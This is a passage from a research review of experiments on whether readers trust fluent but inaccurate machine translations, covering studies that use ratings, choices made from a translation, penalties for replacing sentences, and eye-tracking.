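*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study closer to translation. The researchers told 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, that a system had translated English texts into Chinese and back again. In fact, the researchers had prepared the final English versions in advance. One kind was a ChatGPT paraphrase meant to be easy to read. For the other kind, a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase had dropped or simplified. Each participant saw one kind of version beside the English original and rated the version's quality.

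For simple stories, the more faithful versions scored 0.57 standard deviations higher. These readers could compare the two texts, and they didn't simply reward the easier one. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.01. The source was on the screen, but it was so hard that readers apparently couldn't use it to tell which version was closer.

This only partly fits the idea that people rely on ease when they can't check accuracy, because the easier version of Marcus Aurelius wasn't rated higher either. Both versions were far easier to read than the original, so there may have been little room to make the text easier still. Or some readers may have liked the simpler wording while others noticed the missing content. A single rating of overall quality can't distinguish between these explanations. Mao and colleagues also collected ratings of the two kinds of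 version in separate periods instead of assigning versions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### What would separate the explanations

A good test would start with pairs of translations that have the same meaning, one polished and one clumsy. Some pairs would be accurate and others inaccurate, and the readers wouldn't know the source language. If they believed the polished versions more, that would show that polish matters, but the experimenters would need to vary something else as well to find out why.

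Researchers could print some of the translations faintly. Readers have no reason to associate faint print with bad translation, so if they believed those translations less, ease of reading itself must be affecting their judgment. Neither a learned suspicion of clumsy wording nor a lack of other evidence would produce this result. The earlier studies suggest any such effect would be small, so the experiment would need many participants.

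Researchers could test whether readers learn to treat fluency as a sign of accuracy by having each reader practise on one of two translation systems, with feedback on accuracy after each sentence. One system would make its errors in clumsy English and the other in fluent English. If fluency is a learned cue, readers who practised on the first system should give fluency much more weight when they later judge new translations without feedback. If both groups still gave it the same weight after plenty of practice, that would count against the learned-cue explanation. A comparison between people who grew up with statistical systems and people who have only used recent ones would be a weaker test, because the two groups also differ in age.

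Researchers could also give some readers independent evidence about the meaning, such as a rough word-by-word version of the source, after checking that readers can use it. If those readers no longer trusted polished translations more than clumsy ones, readers had probably been relying on polish because they lacked better evidence. If they could see from the word-by-word version that a smooth sentence was wrong and still believed it more than a clumsy one with the same mistake, lack of evidence couldn't be the whole explanation.

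## Experiments that ask readers how far they trust a translation

The most direct way to find out whether readers trust fluent mistranslations is to show them some and ask. Martindale and Carpuat's 2018 pilot survey was apparently the first to do so. Nobody seems to have repeated it exactly, but Mao and colleagues were still citing its result in 2026. The survey's design matters because that result depends heavily on two short passages of translated news.

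### One clumsy passage and one misleading one

The participants were adults in the United States, recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. Martindale and Carpuat picked five machine-translated passages from the entries to WMT's 2016 competition and presented them as the work of a single translation system. Participants read each translation, chose between two summaries of it with opposite meanings, and rated their trust in the translation and in the system. They then read a human translation of the same passage, reported whether their opinion of the machine translation had changed, and rated the system again.

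Everyone saw the same good translations first, second, third and fifth. The fourth was another good translation for 29 people, a clumsy one for 32, and a misleading one for 28. The misleading version read fairly smoothly, but everyone who checked it beforehand agreed it would give readers the wrong idea. All three versions came from the same original passage, so a difference in topic can't explain the results.

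Martindale and Carpuat expected the misleading version to reduce trust the most. In an earlier face-recognition experiment, people lost more trust in a computer when they had accepted its wrong suggestion than when they had rejected it. To make sure that readers of the misleading passage had taken in the wrong meaning, the researchers kept only those who chose the summary matching the mistranslation. These readers then saw a human translation that contradicted their answer.

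The results were the opposite. In the clumsy group, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 (about 0.87 standard deviations) and returned to its earlier level with the next good translation. In the misleading group, it fell by only 0.21, which was not reliably different from the change in the control group (p = 0.18). Trust in the misleading passage itself averaged 3.00 before readers saw the human translation and 3.11 afterwards.

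That last pair of numbers is the oddest result in the survey. Readers were shown a human translation showing that the machine had got the meaning wrong, yet they thought no worse of the machine's version. They may have noticed the error and not minded, or they may have skimmed the human translation and missed the contradiction. Martindale and Carpuat couldn't tell which, because they didn't ask the comprehension question again after the human translation, and they list this among the survey's limitations. If readers didn't notice, then people can miss an error even with the correction in front of them.

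### What 89 people can and can't rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant can still hide a sizeable effect. The size of the difference between the misleading and control groups, in standard deviations, follows from the reported test statistic and the group sizes:

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}} = 1.36\sqrt{\frac{1}{29}+\frac{1}{28}} \approx 0.36$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval for this estimate runs from about −0.16 to 0.88. The misleading passage may therefore not have reduced trust in the system, or may have reduced it nearly as much as the clumsy one did. With groups this small, the survey had less than an even chance of detecting a true drop of half a standard deviation.

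Martindale and Carpuat also measured the effects of the two passages differently. They compared readers' trust before and after the clumsy passage, but they compared readers of the misleading passage with the control group. The control group's trust was rising at that point, probably because it was recovering from the third passage, which was a good translation but had confused people in all three groups. Part of the misleading passage's effect may have been to stop its readers' trust from recovering.

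A direct comparison of the two groups would probably still show that these readers reacted more to this clumsy passage than to this misleading one. If changes in trust varied about as much in the clumsy group as in the misleading one, the gap of nearly a point between the groups would have a p-value of about 0.01.

The bigger problem is that the clumsy passage, which was supposed to be badly worded but adequate, wasn't very adequate, although its adequacy score was higher than its fluency score. Of the people who answered all the other comprehension questions correctly, half got the question about this passage wrong, as they would if they were guessing between two summaries. Readers who trust a system less after it gives them something unintelligible aren't necessarily valuing fluency over accuracy, since the passage gave them no usable information. A fairer test would use clumsy passages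 that people can understand, such as "there was a fire on 9 days ago".

The groups also differed slightly in other ways. The researchers dropped people in the misleading group who failed their comprehension question, but kept those in the clumsy group who failed theirs because there were so many. At the start, 57 per cent of the misleading group had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31 per cent of the clumsy group and 34 per cent of the control group. People who already like a technology may be slower to turn against it.

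Nothing depended on the readers' answers, either. Martindale and Carpuat suggested that people would take more care if they had something at stake. The later museum study by Xiao and colleagues did ask visitors to act on what they read.

### Sixty-three translators guess at accuracy

One example of each kind of error is too few to generalise from. Martindale and colleagues used far more material in their 2021 study, the source of the "putnik" line, but they asked about belief in individual segments instead of trust in a system. They translated the same 1,976 TED talk segments into English from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. They used neural systems trained on general text because earlier work suggested these would make more fluent errors.

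The judges, 63 professional translators, worked through each talk in order, a stretch at a time. First they saw only the machine's English and scored each segment for fluency and believability. Then they saw the source as well and scored the same segments for adequacy. They scored by direct assessment, a method the WMT organisers used to rank competing systems.

Some judges are harsher than others, so the researchers standardised the scores:

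$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{judge's average}}{\text{judge's standard deviation}}$$

Suppose two judges each give a segment 60 for fluency, and each judge's scores have a standard deviation of 20. If the first judge's average is 50 and the second's is 70, the segment gets z-scores of +0.5 and −0.5 respectively. The researchers averaged the z-scores from all of a segment's judges and labelled it fluent if the result was above zero. They did the same for believability and adequacy.

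"Fluent" here means rated above the judges' own averages, so roughly half the segments will get the label regardless of the system's quality. The Korean system was much weaker than the Arabic one (a BLEU score of 11.6 against 26.6), so some of its "fluent" segments may well have been worse English than some of the Arabic system's "disfluent" ones.

The average scores for each segment were closely related:

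| Correlation between | Arabic | Farsi | Korean | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency and believability | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Believability and adequacy | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Fluency and adequacy | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Some of the 0.94 correlation between fluency and belief probably comes from the method. The same people scored both qualities, one straight after the other, which makes it easy to give similar answers. Averaging over several judges also removes much of the noise in individual opinions, so one reader's scores would correlate less closely. And the researchers didn't vary fluency on its own. Segments with mangled grammar often had mangled meanings too, and readers may have doubted them for either reason.

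Believability did contain something that fluency didn't. This shows up in the partial correlation between believability ($B$) and adequacy ($A$), which is the correlation that remains after allowing for fluency ($F$):

$$r_{BA \cdot F} = \frac{r_{BA} - r_{BF}\,r_{FA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BF}^2)(1-r_{FA}^2)}} = \frac{0.73 - 0.94 \times 0.69}{\sqrt{(1-0.94^2)(1-0.69^2)}} \approx 0.33$$

The same calculation gives about 0.44 for Arabic, 0.20 for Farsi and 0.31 for Korean. So when two segments were equally fluent, the one the translators found more believable tended to be more accurate. The partial correlation between fluency and adequacy, controlling for believability, is only about 0.02, so the more fluent of two equally believable segments was no more likely to be right.

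#### How many errors they believed

Of the segments labelled inadequate, 22.2 per cent were believable: 25.9 per cent for Arabic, 19.4 for Farsi and 21.8 for Korean. It is possible to read the table in the paper as giving shares of all segments instead. But Martindale and colleagues write that most inadequate translations were not believable, and on that reading nearly two-thirds of the inadequate Arabic ones would have been. Combined with the overall shares of adequate and believable segments, the figures work out roughly like this:

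| Per 100 segments | Believable | Not believable |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 43 | 9 |
| Inadequate | 11 | 37 |

Before seeing the source, the translators guessed correctly whether the translation was adequate for about 80 segments in 100. They believed 11 inadequate segments, a fifth of all the segments they found believable. They also doubted nine adequate ones, and this kind of mistake can cause harm too, for example when a reader ignores a correct warning because it sounds wrong.

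These figures don't measure how often people believe serious mistranslations, because a segment counted as inadequate if it scored below average, which could mean anything from a small omission to complete nonsense. The Arabic system had the most training data and the best translations, yet its errors were the most believable. Martindale and colleagues suggest that extra data may improve fluency as well as accuracy, and so make the remaining errors more convincing. The Korean system doesn't fit this pattern, because it was the weakest of the three but its errors were more believable than the Farsi system's.

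#### Good English that nobody believed

The translators found 93 per cent of the fluent segments believable, compared with 10 per cent of the disfluent ones. The exceptions suggest that fluency wasn't all they considered. They didn't believe "the only natural thing is that my son is the vending machine" or "if you want a long time, I'm actually doing something about it", which is grammatical but has no clear meaning. Odd phrases such as "kidney steel" and "iron code" also made segments hard to believe.

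Common sense can also mislead readers. "I am the emperor of orange. I am emperor of orange" was fluent and adequate, but the translators didn't believe it, though speakers at TED talks do sometimes say strange things. "This is my lady" was fluent and believable but wrong. Probably no one could have caught that error from the English alone, because the sentence is so ordinary.

This evidence suggests that readers miss fluent errors when the errors are also plausible. Readers in the pilot must have found the misleading passage plausible enough to accept its meaning, but Martindale and Carpuat used only one such passage. They suggested adding fluent translations that are obviously wrong, to find out whether readers lose more trust when they can spot the error. This would show whether readers keep trusting a fluent mistranslation because they don't notice the error or because they don't mind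 it.

#### Why translators aren't typical readers

The judges all had at least advanced proficiency in a foreign language, and they were salaried, so they could spend about two minutes on each segment. Someone reading a foreign news story on a phone won't do that. The judges also knew what kind of language the English had been translated from. Martindale and colleagues mention a Chinese idiom for boasting that translates literally as "blowing a little more cow". A translator who knows Chinese would probably recognise it and guess the meaning, while most other readers would be puzzled.

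The order of the task gave the judges a further advantage. After guessing how believable the translation of one stretch of a talk was, they saw the source for it before moving on to the next. They could learn what the talk was about and what sort of mistakes the system made, much like the people in the psychology experiments who got feedback after each answer. Without these advantages, lay readers would probably be worse at telling accurate translations from inaccurate ones, and they might rely on fluency even more. Martindale and colleagues say that testing this would require a wider range of judges.

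### Correcting the wording in stages

A Dutch experiment by van Egdom and Pluymaekers, reported in *Why go the extra mile?*, came fairly close to isolating the effect of polish. A statistical system translated a telecommunications company's advice about phishing and a set of software instructions from English into Dutch. Translation students then produced four versions of each, from minimally to fully corrected. The phishing text went to 77 people and the software text to 81 IT students and graduates, and each person read only one version.

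Among other things, the readers rated the company behind the text on pairs of adjectives such as honest or dishonest, reliable or unreliable, and credible or incredible. The average rating changed as follows from each version to the next:

| Corrections added | Phishing advice | Software instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and wrong words | +1.46 | +0.94 |
| Logic, cohesion and terminology | +1.15 | +0.61 |
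| Style and idiom | −0.43 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |

The final stage, which was the closest to pure polish, made no reliable difference to the company's image, even though the students changed much of the wording. In the phishing text, the changes to style and idiom left only about 75 per cent of the wording intact, whereas the second set of corrections left about 96 per cent intact and still raised the rating by more than a point. Readers of the software text noticed the stylistic improvements and gave it better marks for language and style, but they didn't think better of the company.

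Correcting errors can make a sender look more trustworthy, but past a certain point, more elegant wording may not help. The first two stages don't test wording alone, because replacing a wrong word or repairing the logic can also change the meaning. The readers were also judging a company, not whether a translation matched its source. Still, the bottom row is evidence against the view that smoother wording always earns more trust.

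Some evidence also suggests that accuracy affects trust when readers can see it. Mao and colleagues asked about both quality and trust in the supposed translation system in their experiment with simple stories and Marcus Aurelius, where the source was on the screen. For the simple stories, trust averaged 7.43 out of 10 among people who saw the more faithful versions and 6.70 among those who saw the easier ones. For Marcus Aurelius, the averages were 6.57 and 6.73, too close to tell apart. The less faithful stories were simplified rather than wrong, and the researchers urge caution because the contrast between the two kinds of text was only just significant (p = 0.041). Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that readers simply care more about wording than meaning. It fits better with the other explanation for the 2018 result, that meaning is harder to judge.

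### Telling readers that a machine translated it

Readers also bring opinions about machines to a translation. Researchers can measure the effect of these opinions by labelling the same text as either a human or a machine translation.

*Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation* (Asscher and Glikson, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 284 people were shown the same translation, presented as the work of either a machine or a human. The translation was for an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful. People rated it as less accurate and less reliable when they thought a machine had produced it, and translators and non-translators showed the same bias. Those who thought less of the translation were also keener to change the message. However, a general suspicion of machines doesn't protect readers much, because if a label lowers trust in good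 and bad translations equally, it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

Labels don't always have this effect. Rossetti, O'Brien and Cadwell (2020), in *Comprehension and Trust in Crises*, gave 61 native Italian speakers messages about preparing for floods. They labelled some as raw output from Google Translate and others as corrected by a person, though a researcher had corrected them all. On a scale from 1 to 4, trust averaged 3.29 for the "raw" messages and 3.35 for the "corrected" ones, and how likely people were to follow the instructions didn't differ significantly either.

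This experiment compared uncorrected machine translation with corrected machine translation, so readers may already have distrusted both, or neither. Each message always carried the same label, so a more convincing message could have offset a less trusted label. Scores were also so close to the top of the scale that a difference would have been hard to see. The readers' explanations are more informative. One reader trusted a message because it had no errors and "you can't tell that it's an automatic translation". Far more often, readers mentioned how clear, sensible or helpful the advice was, or that it came from emergency managers.

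People tended to trust messages more when they found them easier to understand. The correlation was 0.53 for the "raw" translations, 0.55 for the "corrected" ones, and 0.69 for messages in the original English. This is consistent with the idea that easy reading increases trust, but because the correlation was highest for untranslated messages, it may not reflect trust in translation specifically.

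How much readers like a text can also affect whether they think a human or a machine translated it. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, had avid readers compare human and AI translations of novels without telling them which was which. The readers identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 comparisons, and they tended to prefer the one they thought was human. They may have liked a translation less because they thought it was a machine's, or decided it was a machine's because they didn't enjoy it. Only experiments that assign the label can separate these two explanations.

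A machine-translation label can help in conversation. In *How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues paired 32 English speakers with native Mandarin speakers who also knew English. Each pair exchanged typed messages to reproduce a route on a map. Half of the pairs used Google Translate, and the rest wrote in English. Regardless of which the pairs used, the researchers told half of the English speakers that their partner's messages were machine-translated and the other half that they were not.

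English speakers who believed that a machine was translating their partner's messages blamed the partner less for misunderstandings than those who did not (1.28 against 1.64 on a seven-point scale) and had a better impression of them (5.21 against 4.42). When the partner was really writing in English, this belief also made the messages seem clearer (5.69 against 4.54). Gao and colleagues suspect that people who expected machine translation had low expectations, which a Mandarin speaker's imperfect English easily exceeded. The study was small and predates neural translation, when people had good reason to expect garbled messages. People who now expect fluent translations might be less forgiving of the same English.

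## Experiments in which readers act on a translation

Because people's ratings may not match what they do, Xiao and colleagues asked their museum visitors to retrace the steps of a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost an item in the museum. Each visitor worked from four of her messages, shown in Spanish with an English translation. For each message, visitors said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then found out whether they had chosen correctly.

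Of the four translations, the first and last were correct and the middle two were wrong. Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned each visitor to one kind of error: a harmless fluency error, a harmless adequacy error or a harmful adequacy error. An error was harmful if it made the wrong picture look like the better match.

### One mistake, two pairs of pictures

One message, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas", means "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages", but the translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." The correct picture showed a floor with characters and signs from many languages. The incorrect one showed sticky notes on a wall, with the words "One word I love from another language is ...". Anyone who thought the message was about writing would probably choose the notes.

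The harmless version used the same Spanish and English text and the same picture of the floor, but its wrong picture showed a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen. That picture has little to do with writing in many languages, so a visitor could believe the mistranslation and still choose the picture of the floor. The harm an error does therefore depends on the decision the reader faces as well as on the words.

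Real translation errors rarely suited the museum, so Xiao and colleagues made their own. They had language models translate short Spanish sentences, sometimes after misspelling or rewording the Spanish to provoke mistakes. English and Spanish speakers then checked the sentences and pictures. These are some of the results:

| Kind of error | What the Spanish means | English translation |
|---|---|---|
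| Harmless, fluency | I touched the white speakers hanging from the tree. | I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol. |
| Harmless, fluency | I looked at a string instrument in a display case. | Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase. |
| Harmless, adequacy | I went up to the third floor. | Take it to the third floor. |
| Harmless, adequacy | I heard the babbling of a little baby girl. | I listened to the babbles of a little baby. |
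| Harmful, adequacy | I saw a story come to life. | I saw history come to life. |
| Harmful, adequacy | I sat in the seat at the front of the auditorium. | I sat in the seat at the front of the classroom. |

The labels don't cleanly separate fluency from adequacy. "Aol" isn't an English word, but it also loses the reference to the tree, and "bristle instrument" is both a mistranslation and clumsy English. The baby sentence hardly contains an error. There were only four sentences for each kind of error, and each visitor saw two of them, so a single odd sentence could noticeably affect the results.

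### What the visitors noticed and chose

The results depended on how much Spanish the visitors said they knew:

| | No Spanish (63 people) | Some Spanish (353) | High proficiency (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated fluency errors below correct translations? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rated adequacy errors below correct translations? | No | No | Yes |
| Chose worse after harmful adequacy errors? | Yes | Yes | No |

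In the statistical model, a harmful adequacy error multiplied the odds of choosing the right picture by $e^{-2.18}$, or about 0.11. For example, a visitor with a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly after a good translation (odds of nine to one) would have about a 50 per cent chance after a harmful mistranslation. The other two kinds of error had no significant effect on choices.

This supports the claim that readers miss errors in fluent translations and shows that they act on those errors. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to how large it is in everyday life, because Xiao and colleagues chose the pictures so that the mistranslations would mislead people.

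The finding for visitors with some Spanish is the most reliable. About 118 of them saw each kind of error, assuming the random assignment came out even. They could tell something was wrong when a translation had fluency errors, but they rated translations with even harmful adequacy errors about as highly as correct ones. They didn't know enough Spanish to recognize that "una historia" means a story rather than history.

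More surprisingly, people with no Spanish didn't rate the fluency errors lower, even though English speakers had spotted those errors in the earlier checks without seeing the Spanish. One possible reason is that the group had only about 21 people for each kind of error, so a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance. Another is that someone who can't read Spanish might sensibly answer the question with "unclear" for every translation, good or bad. That would fit the finding that people with less Spanish gave lower ratings overall.

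The high-proficiency group was smaller still, with about 12 people for each kind of error. Its members noticed the errors, so that effect must have been large enough to show up, but the lack of a significant drop in their choices doesn't prove that the errors had no influence on what they chose.

### Belief or lack of an alternative

Visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices, but confidence didn't vary significantly with the kind of error. Visitors were about as confident after a harmful mistranslation as after a correct translation.

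Xiao and colleagues blame the lack of a checking strategy, not belief in the translations. At the end, visitors said whether they had used intuition or no strategy, compared the two texts, or drawn on their knowledge of Spanish. Those who saw harmful errors were more likely to say they had compared the texts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that losing points prompted them to try harder, though their choices show that the extra effort didn't help much.

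This explanation fits the 63 people who knew no Spanish better than the 353 who knew some. The larger group rated translations with adequacy errors about as highly as correct ones, so they seem to have believed the inaccurate translations. They may have used a strategy, such as looking for familiar words, that wrongly reassured them.

Everyone had to pick a picture, so the choices can't show whether readers believed the translation or just had no alternative. To separate the two, an experiment would have to let people decline to choose or pay for better information.

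The stakes were also low, since participants who chose wrongly lost only points in a game. Visitors to a language museum who volunteer for a study may examine translations more closely than most people do. Higher stakes might make readers more careful, but even a careful reader who knows no Spanish wouldn't know that "history" should have been "a story".

### A harmless blemish and a costly mistake

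After the four messages, visitors rated on a five-point scale how willing they were to use the translator again. The averages were 2.81 for those who had seen harmless fluency errors, 2.90 for harmful adequacy errors and 3.00 for harmless adequacy errors. The first two averages were significantly lower than the third but didn't differ significantly from each other.

In the 2018 pilot survey, the misleading passage had no significant effect on trust, perhaps because readers never realised that it was wrong. When a mistranslation led the museum visitors to pick the wrong picture, they learned of the mistake straight away and trusted the system less. However, the feedback covered only their choice, so they couldn't be sure that the translation was to blame, and some may have blamed themselves or the pictures.

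The result for fluency errors gives some support to the idea that people judge clumsy wording harshly. The odd English did not significantly worsen these visitors' choices, yet they were no more willing to use the translator again than visitors whom it had misled. But if people simply cared more about wording than meaning, the harmful adequacy errors should have reduced this willingness clearly less than the fluency errors did, and they did not.

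These differences are all small, at most 0.19 of a point, and each average has a standard error of about 0.2. Some of that uncertainty may be shared by all the groups and cancel out when they are compared, but the gap of 0.10 between harmful and harmless adequacy errors is still a weak basis for a conclusion. No group saw only correct translations. The closest to such a group is the visitors with harmless adequacy errors, since most of them neither noticed the errors nor suffered from them.

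### Seeing a source and being able to use it

The Spanish original was on the screen throughout the museum task, but most visitors couldn't use it to catch the adequacy errors. Mao and colleagues distinguish between having access to a source and being able to evaluate a translation against it. To check a translation, a reader has to understand the source, find the matching part of the translation and notice what has changed. A person who knows no Spanish usually fails at the first step, though a few words may be recognizable. "Auditorio" looks like "auditorium", so an attentive visitor might have questioned "classroom".

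Mao and colleagues removed the language barrier by having people compare English originals with English versions that had supposedly passed through Chinese. Three panels on the screen showed the original, the Chinese and the final English, and participants could read all but the Chinese. Two of the originals were stories that ChatGPT had written to suit primary school pupils, with sentences averaging 15 words. The other two were passages from an old translation of Marcus Aurelius, with sentences averaging 72 words. Each person saw either the two stories or the two passages.

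Mao and colleagues used software to check that the more faithful versions really kept more of the originals. One measure was the overlap in content words, which leaves out words such as "the" and "of":

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of different content words in both texts}}{\text{number of different content words in either text}}$$

An overlap of 1 would mean that the two texts used exactly the same content words. BERTScore uses a neural network to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning, and COMET uses one to estimate translation quality. A fourth measure, the Flesch score, uses the length of a text's words and sentences to estimate how easy it is to read.

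| | Stories, easier version | Stories, more faithful version | Marcus Aurelius, easier version | Marcus Aurelius, more faithful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in Flesch score over the original | 14.1 | 4.8 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| Overlap in content words | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| COMET | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Readers' quality rating (1–7) | 5.27 | 5.85 | 5.21 | 5.23 |

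The more faithful versions of the stories received higher quality ratings, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.92 of a point for the difference, and the pattern was the same for both stories. For Marcus Aurelius the interval ran from −0.38 to 0.41, so a modest preference in either direction remains possible. The effect of faithfulness differed significantly between the two kinds of text (p = 0.034).

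Readers didn't rate the more faithful Marcus Aurelius versions higher, even though the versions differed from each other about as much as the story versions did, or more. Restoring content raised word overlap by about the same amount for both (0.31 and 0.34), and it raised BERTScore and COMET more for Marcus Aurelius.

Difficulty may not be the only reason, because the philosophical passages were also older and differed in subject and style. Two texts of each kind are too few to separate these influences. Even the more faithful versions of Marcus Aurelius had an overlap of only 0.45, so the more and less faithful versions alike may have seemed to readers like loose paraphrases.

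Mao and colleagues also made checking easier than it is in ordinary translation. The original and the final version were both in English, so a reader could match words by eye without thinking much about their meaning. Someone comparing Spanish with English can do this only with names, numbers and words that look alike. If people struggle to use a source in their own language when the text is hard, showing them one in a language they barely know is unlikely to protect them from translation errors.

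The participants only gave ratings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether faithfulness would have changed what they did. They came closest to making a decision when they rated how comfortable they would be using the system to translate personal information, and their answers did not differ reliably between the two kinds of version.

Some people who can check a translation still defer to it. Qiu and Pym (2024), in *Fatal flaws?*, showed a Chinese historical drama with uncorrected machine-translated subtitles to nine people who knew no Chinese and seven who were studying it. The subtitles translated the name of the capital, Jinling, as "Golden" in one place and "Golden Tomb" in another. One of the students heard "Jinling" on the soundtrack but decided to trust the subtitles.

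Another subtitle turned an idiom about a physically weak man into a rumour that he "has no hands". One viewer who knew no Chinese went back through the video to look for a character who had lost his hands. Strange content can prompt people to check without leading them to the right answer. Only three of the ten viewers who pointed out errors said the errors had reduced their trust in the subtitles. The study was very small, but it suggests that people will tolerate a lot of nonsense in subtitles if they are enjoying the show.

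### Paying to replace a doubtful sentence

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 participants heard passages of spoken French and saw a machine translation of each sentence into English. Unlike the museum visitors, they could replace any machine-translated sentence with a professional translation, but doing so carried a penalty. A separate AI system then had to answer a multiple-choice question from the English text.

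Participants earned 12 points if the system answered correctly, minus a share for each sentence they had replaced. Replacing one of four sentences cut the reward to nine points, and replacing all four cut it to zero. Participants lost six points if they left in an error that made the system answer wrongly.

Of the 16 passages, 11 contained an error that would make the system fail. Someone who accepted everything would therefore score

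$$5 \times 12 - 11 \times 6 = -6$$

and someone who replaced everything would score zero. Guessing does better than either. If every passage had four sentences and each of the 11 bad ones had a single harmful error, replacing two sentences at random would earn six points on each good passage and break even on the bad ones, for an expected total of 30.

People with basic French averaged 38.5 points, those with intermediate French 40.5 and fluent speakers 57.0. The first two groups scored only slightly better than random guessing would have under these assumptions. Intermediate and fluent speakers improved with practice, but people with basic French did not. The groups had only 13 to 18 members each, and about two-thirds of participants had extra help on the screen, so these scores don't show precisely how people do unaided.

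Han and colleagues compared each score with the best possible one to find out which errors people learned to catch. Participants fell an average of 6.3 points short when the error made the English unnatural or incomplete, and 7.5 points short when it involved a topic the system handled badly, usually sport. They also improved fastest on unnatural or incomplete sentences. So with feedback and a reason to care, people learned to treat clumsy wording as a warning, as the learned-cue explanation predicts.

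For people with basic French, however, rare words and names were the most useful clue. These readers fell 6.9 points short of the best score on errors involving rare words and names, compared with 7.2 points on unnatural or incomplete sentences. They may already have known that machines get names wrong. The category of unnatural or incomplete sentences also mixes fluency with adequacy, because a sentence with something missing may still read well.

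Some errors are noticeable only when a reader compares sentences. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had native speakers of Arabic, Russian and Romanian read translated stories and count the people in them. Every story had only one person, but a translation might use "her" for an architect in one sentence and "his" in the next, so a reader would reasonably count two.

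EuroLLM 22B, a language model for European languages, had the best or joint-best automatic quality scores in all three languages, but readers of its translations counted correctly only 77 to 81 per cent of the time. Readers of translations by Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with slightly lower quality scores, counted correctly 87 to 89 per cent of the time. A high quality score therefore didn't guarantee that readers would get the facts right.

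### When people talk through a machine

Conversation gives people another way to discover errors, because a puzzling reply can reveal that a message was mistranslated. But many experiments on translated conversation can show whether translation helps a group, but not whether its fluency or its accuracy made the difference. Yamashita, Inaba and colleagues (2009), in *Difficulties in establishing common ground in multiparty groups using machine translation*, had some groups of Chinese, Korean and Japanese speakers communicate in English and others in their own languages through machine translation. Zhang, Owusu and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Global Team Meetings Between Language-Based Subgroups*, gave the English and Mandarin speakers in some teams translated records of each other's discussions before a joint meeting, and gave other teams none.

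Recordings of translated conversations suggest that many misunderstandings pass without comment. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025) describes online meetings in which volunteers spoke different languages and used live speech translation. Two annotators read the records of 14 of these meetings and marked 222 misunderstandings, some of which were counted twice because both annotators covered most of the meetings. They attributed 36.5 per cent to translation errors and the rest to delays, technical faults and ordinary confusion. In 42.9 per cent of all cases, the speakers showed no sign of noticing the misunderstanding. The proportion for translation errors alone could be higher or lower.

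A translation's wording can't influence a sender who doesn't know the target language, so studying senders can show how much people trust a translation without that influence. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers who didn't know Portuguese recorded spoken requests about matters such as medical symptoms or hotel bookings. One of four systems translated each request into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered questions about the translation, and a bilingual person marked the answers and rated the translation's overall quality.

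The senders rated the translation twice, before and after seeing these results. They said how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they were satisfied with it, trusted it to convey their message and would use it in real life:

| Senders | Trust before | Trust after | Change in average of all three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.05 | 3.84 | −0.19 |
| Black Americans | 3.66 | 3.48 | −0.20 |
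| Native Hindi speakers | 3.74 | 3.36 | −0.40 |

Ratings fell most among the Hindi speakers, whose requests also received the worst translations. Trust was high at the start even though the senders couldn't tell good Portuguese from bad, so fluency can't explain it. Some of readers' trust in a fluent translation may likewise be trust in the technology, which they would extend to a clumsier version too. However, the senders were playing a role and might have been more cautious about a real medical request.

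Once the senders had the results, their ratings followed fairly closely how well the translations had conveyed their meaning. Their combined ratings correlated at 0.63 with the share of questions that the Portuguese speaker had answered correctly, and at 0.56 with the bilingual person's quality score. Attanasio and colleagues had shown the senders both figures, so the correlations partly reflect which one they took more notice of. The senders seem to have given more weight to the share of correct answers, which was evidence that their message had got through, than to the general quality score.

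## Eye-tracking and comprehension tests

Readers give ratings and make choices after they have finished reading. Eye-tracking records the reading as it happens, so it can pick up hesitation that readers forget or don't think worth mentioning. But readers' eyes can respond only to the words on the screen, so a mistranslation that reads well and makes sense should not slow them down, and an eye-tracker should detect very little. Comprehension tests can catch such an error because they check what the reader took the text to mean.

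### What eye movements reveal

When people read, their eyes make a brief pause, called a fixation, on one spot and then jump to another, taking in almost nothing during the jump, as Jakobi, Reich and colleagues explain in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026). According to Colman, Fonteyne and colleagues in *GECO-MT* (2022), a fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds on average, and a jump covers seven to nine letters. Some jumps, called regressions, go back to earlier words.

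Researchers use these recordings to measure how often and how long a reader looked at each word. Tomczak-Łukaszewska (2025), in *Spotlight on the reader*, distinguishes early measures from late ones. Early measures, such as the time a reader spends on a word before first leaving it, mostly reflect recognising the word. Late measures, such as rereading, reflect working out how the word fits the meaning of the sentence.

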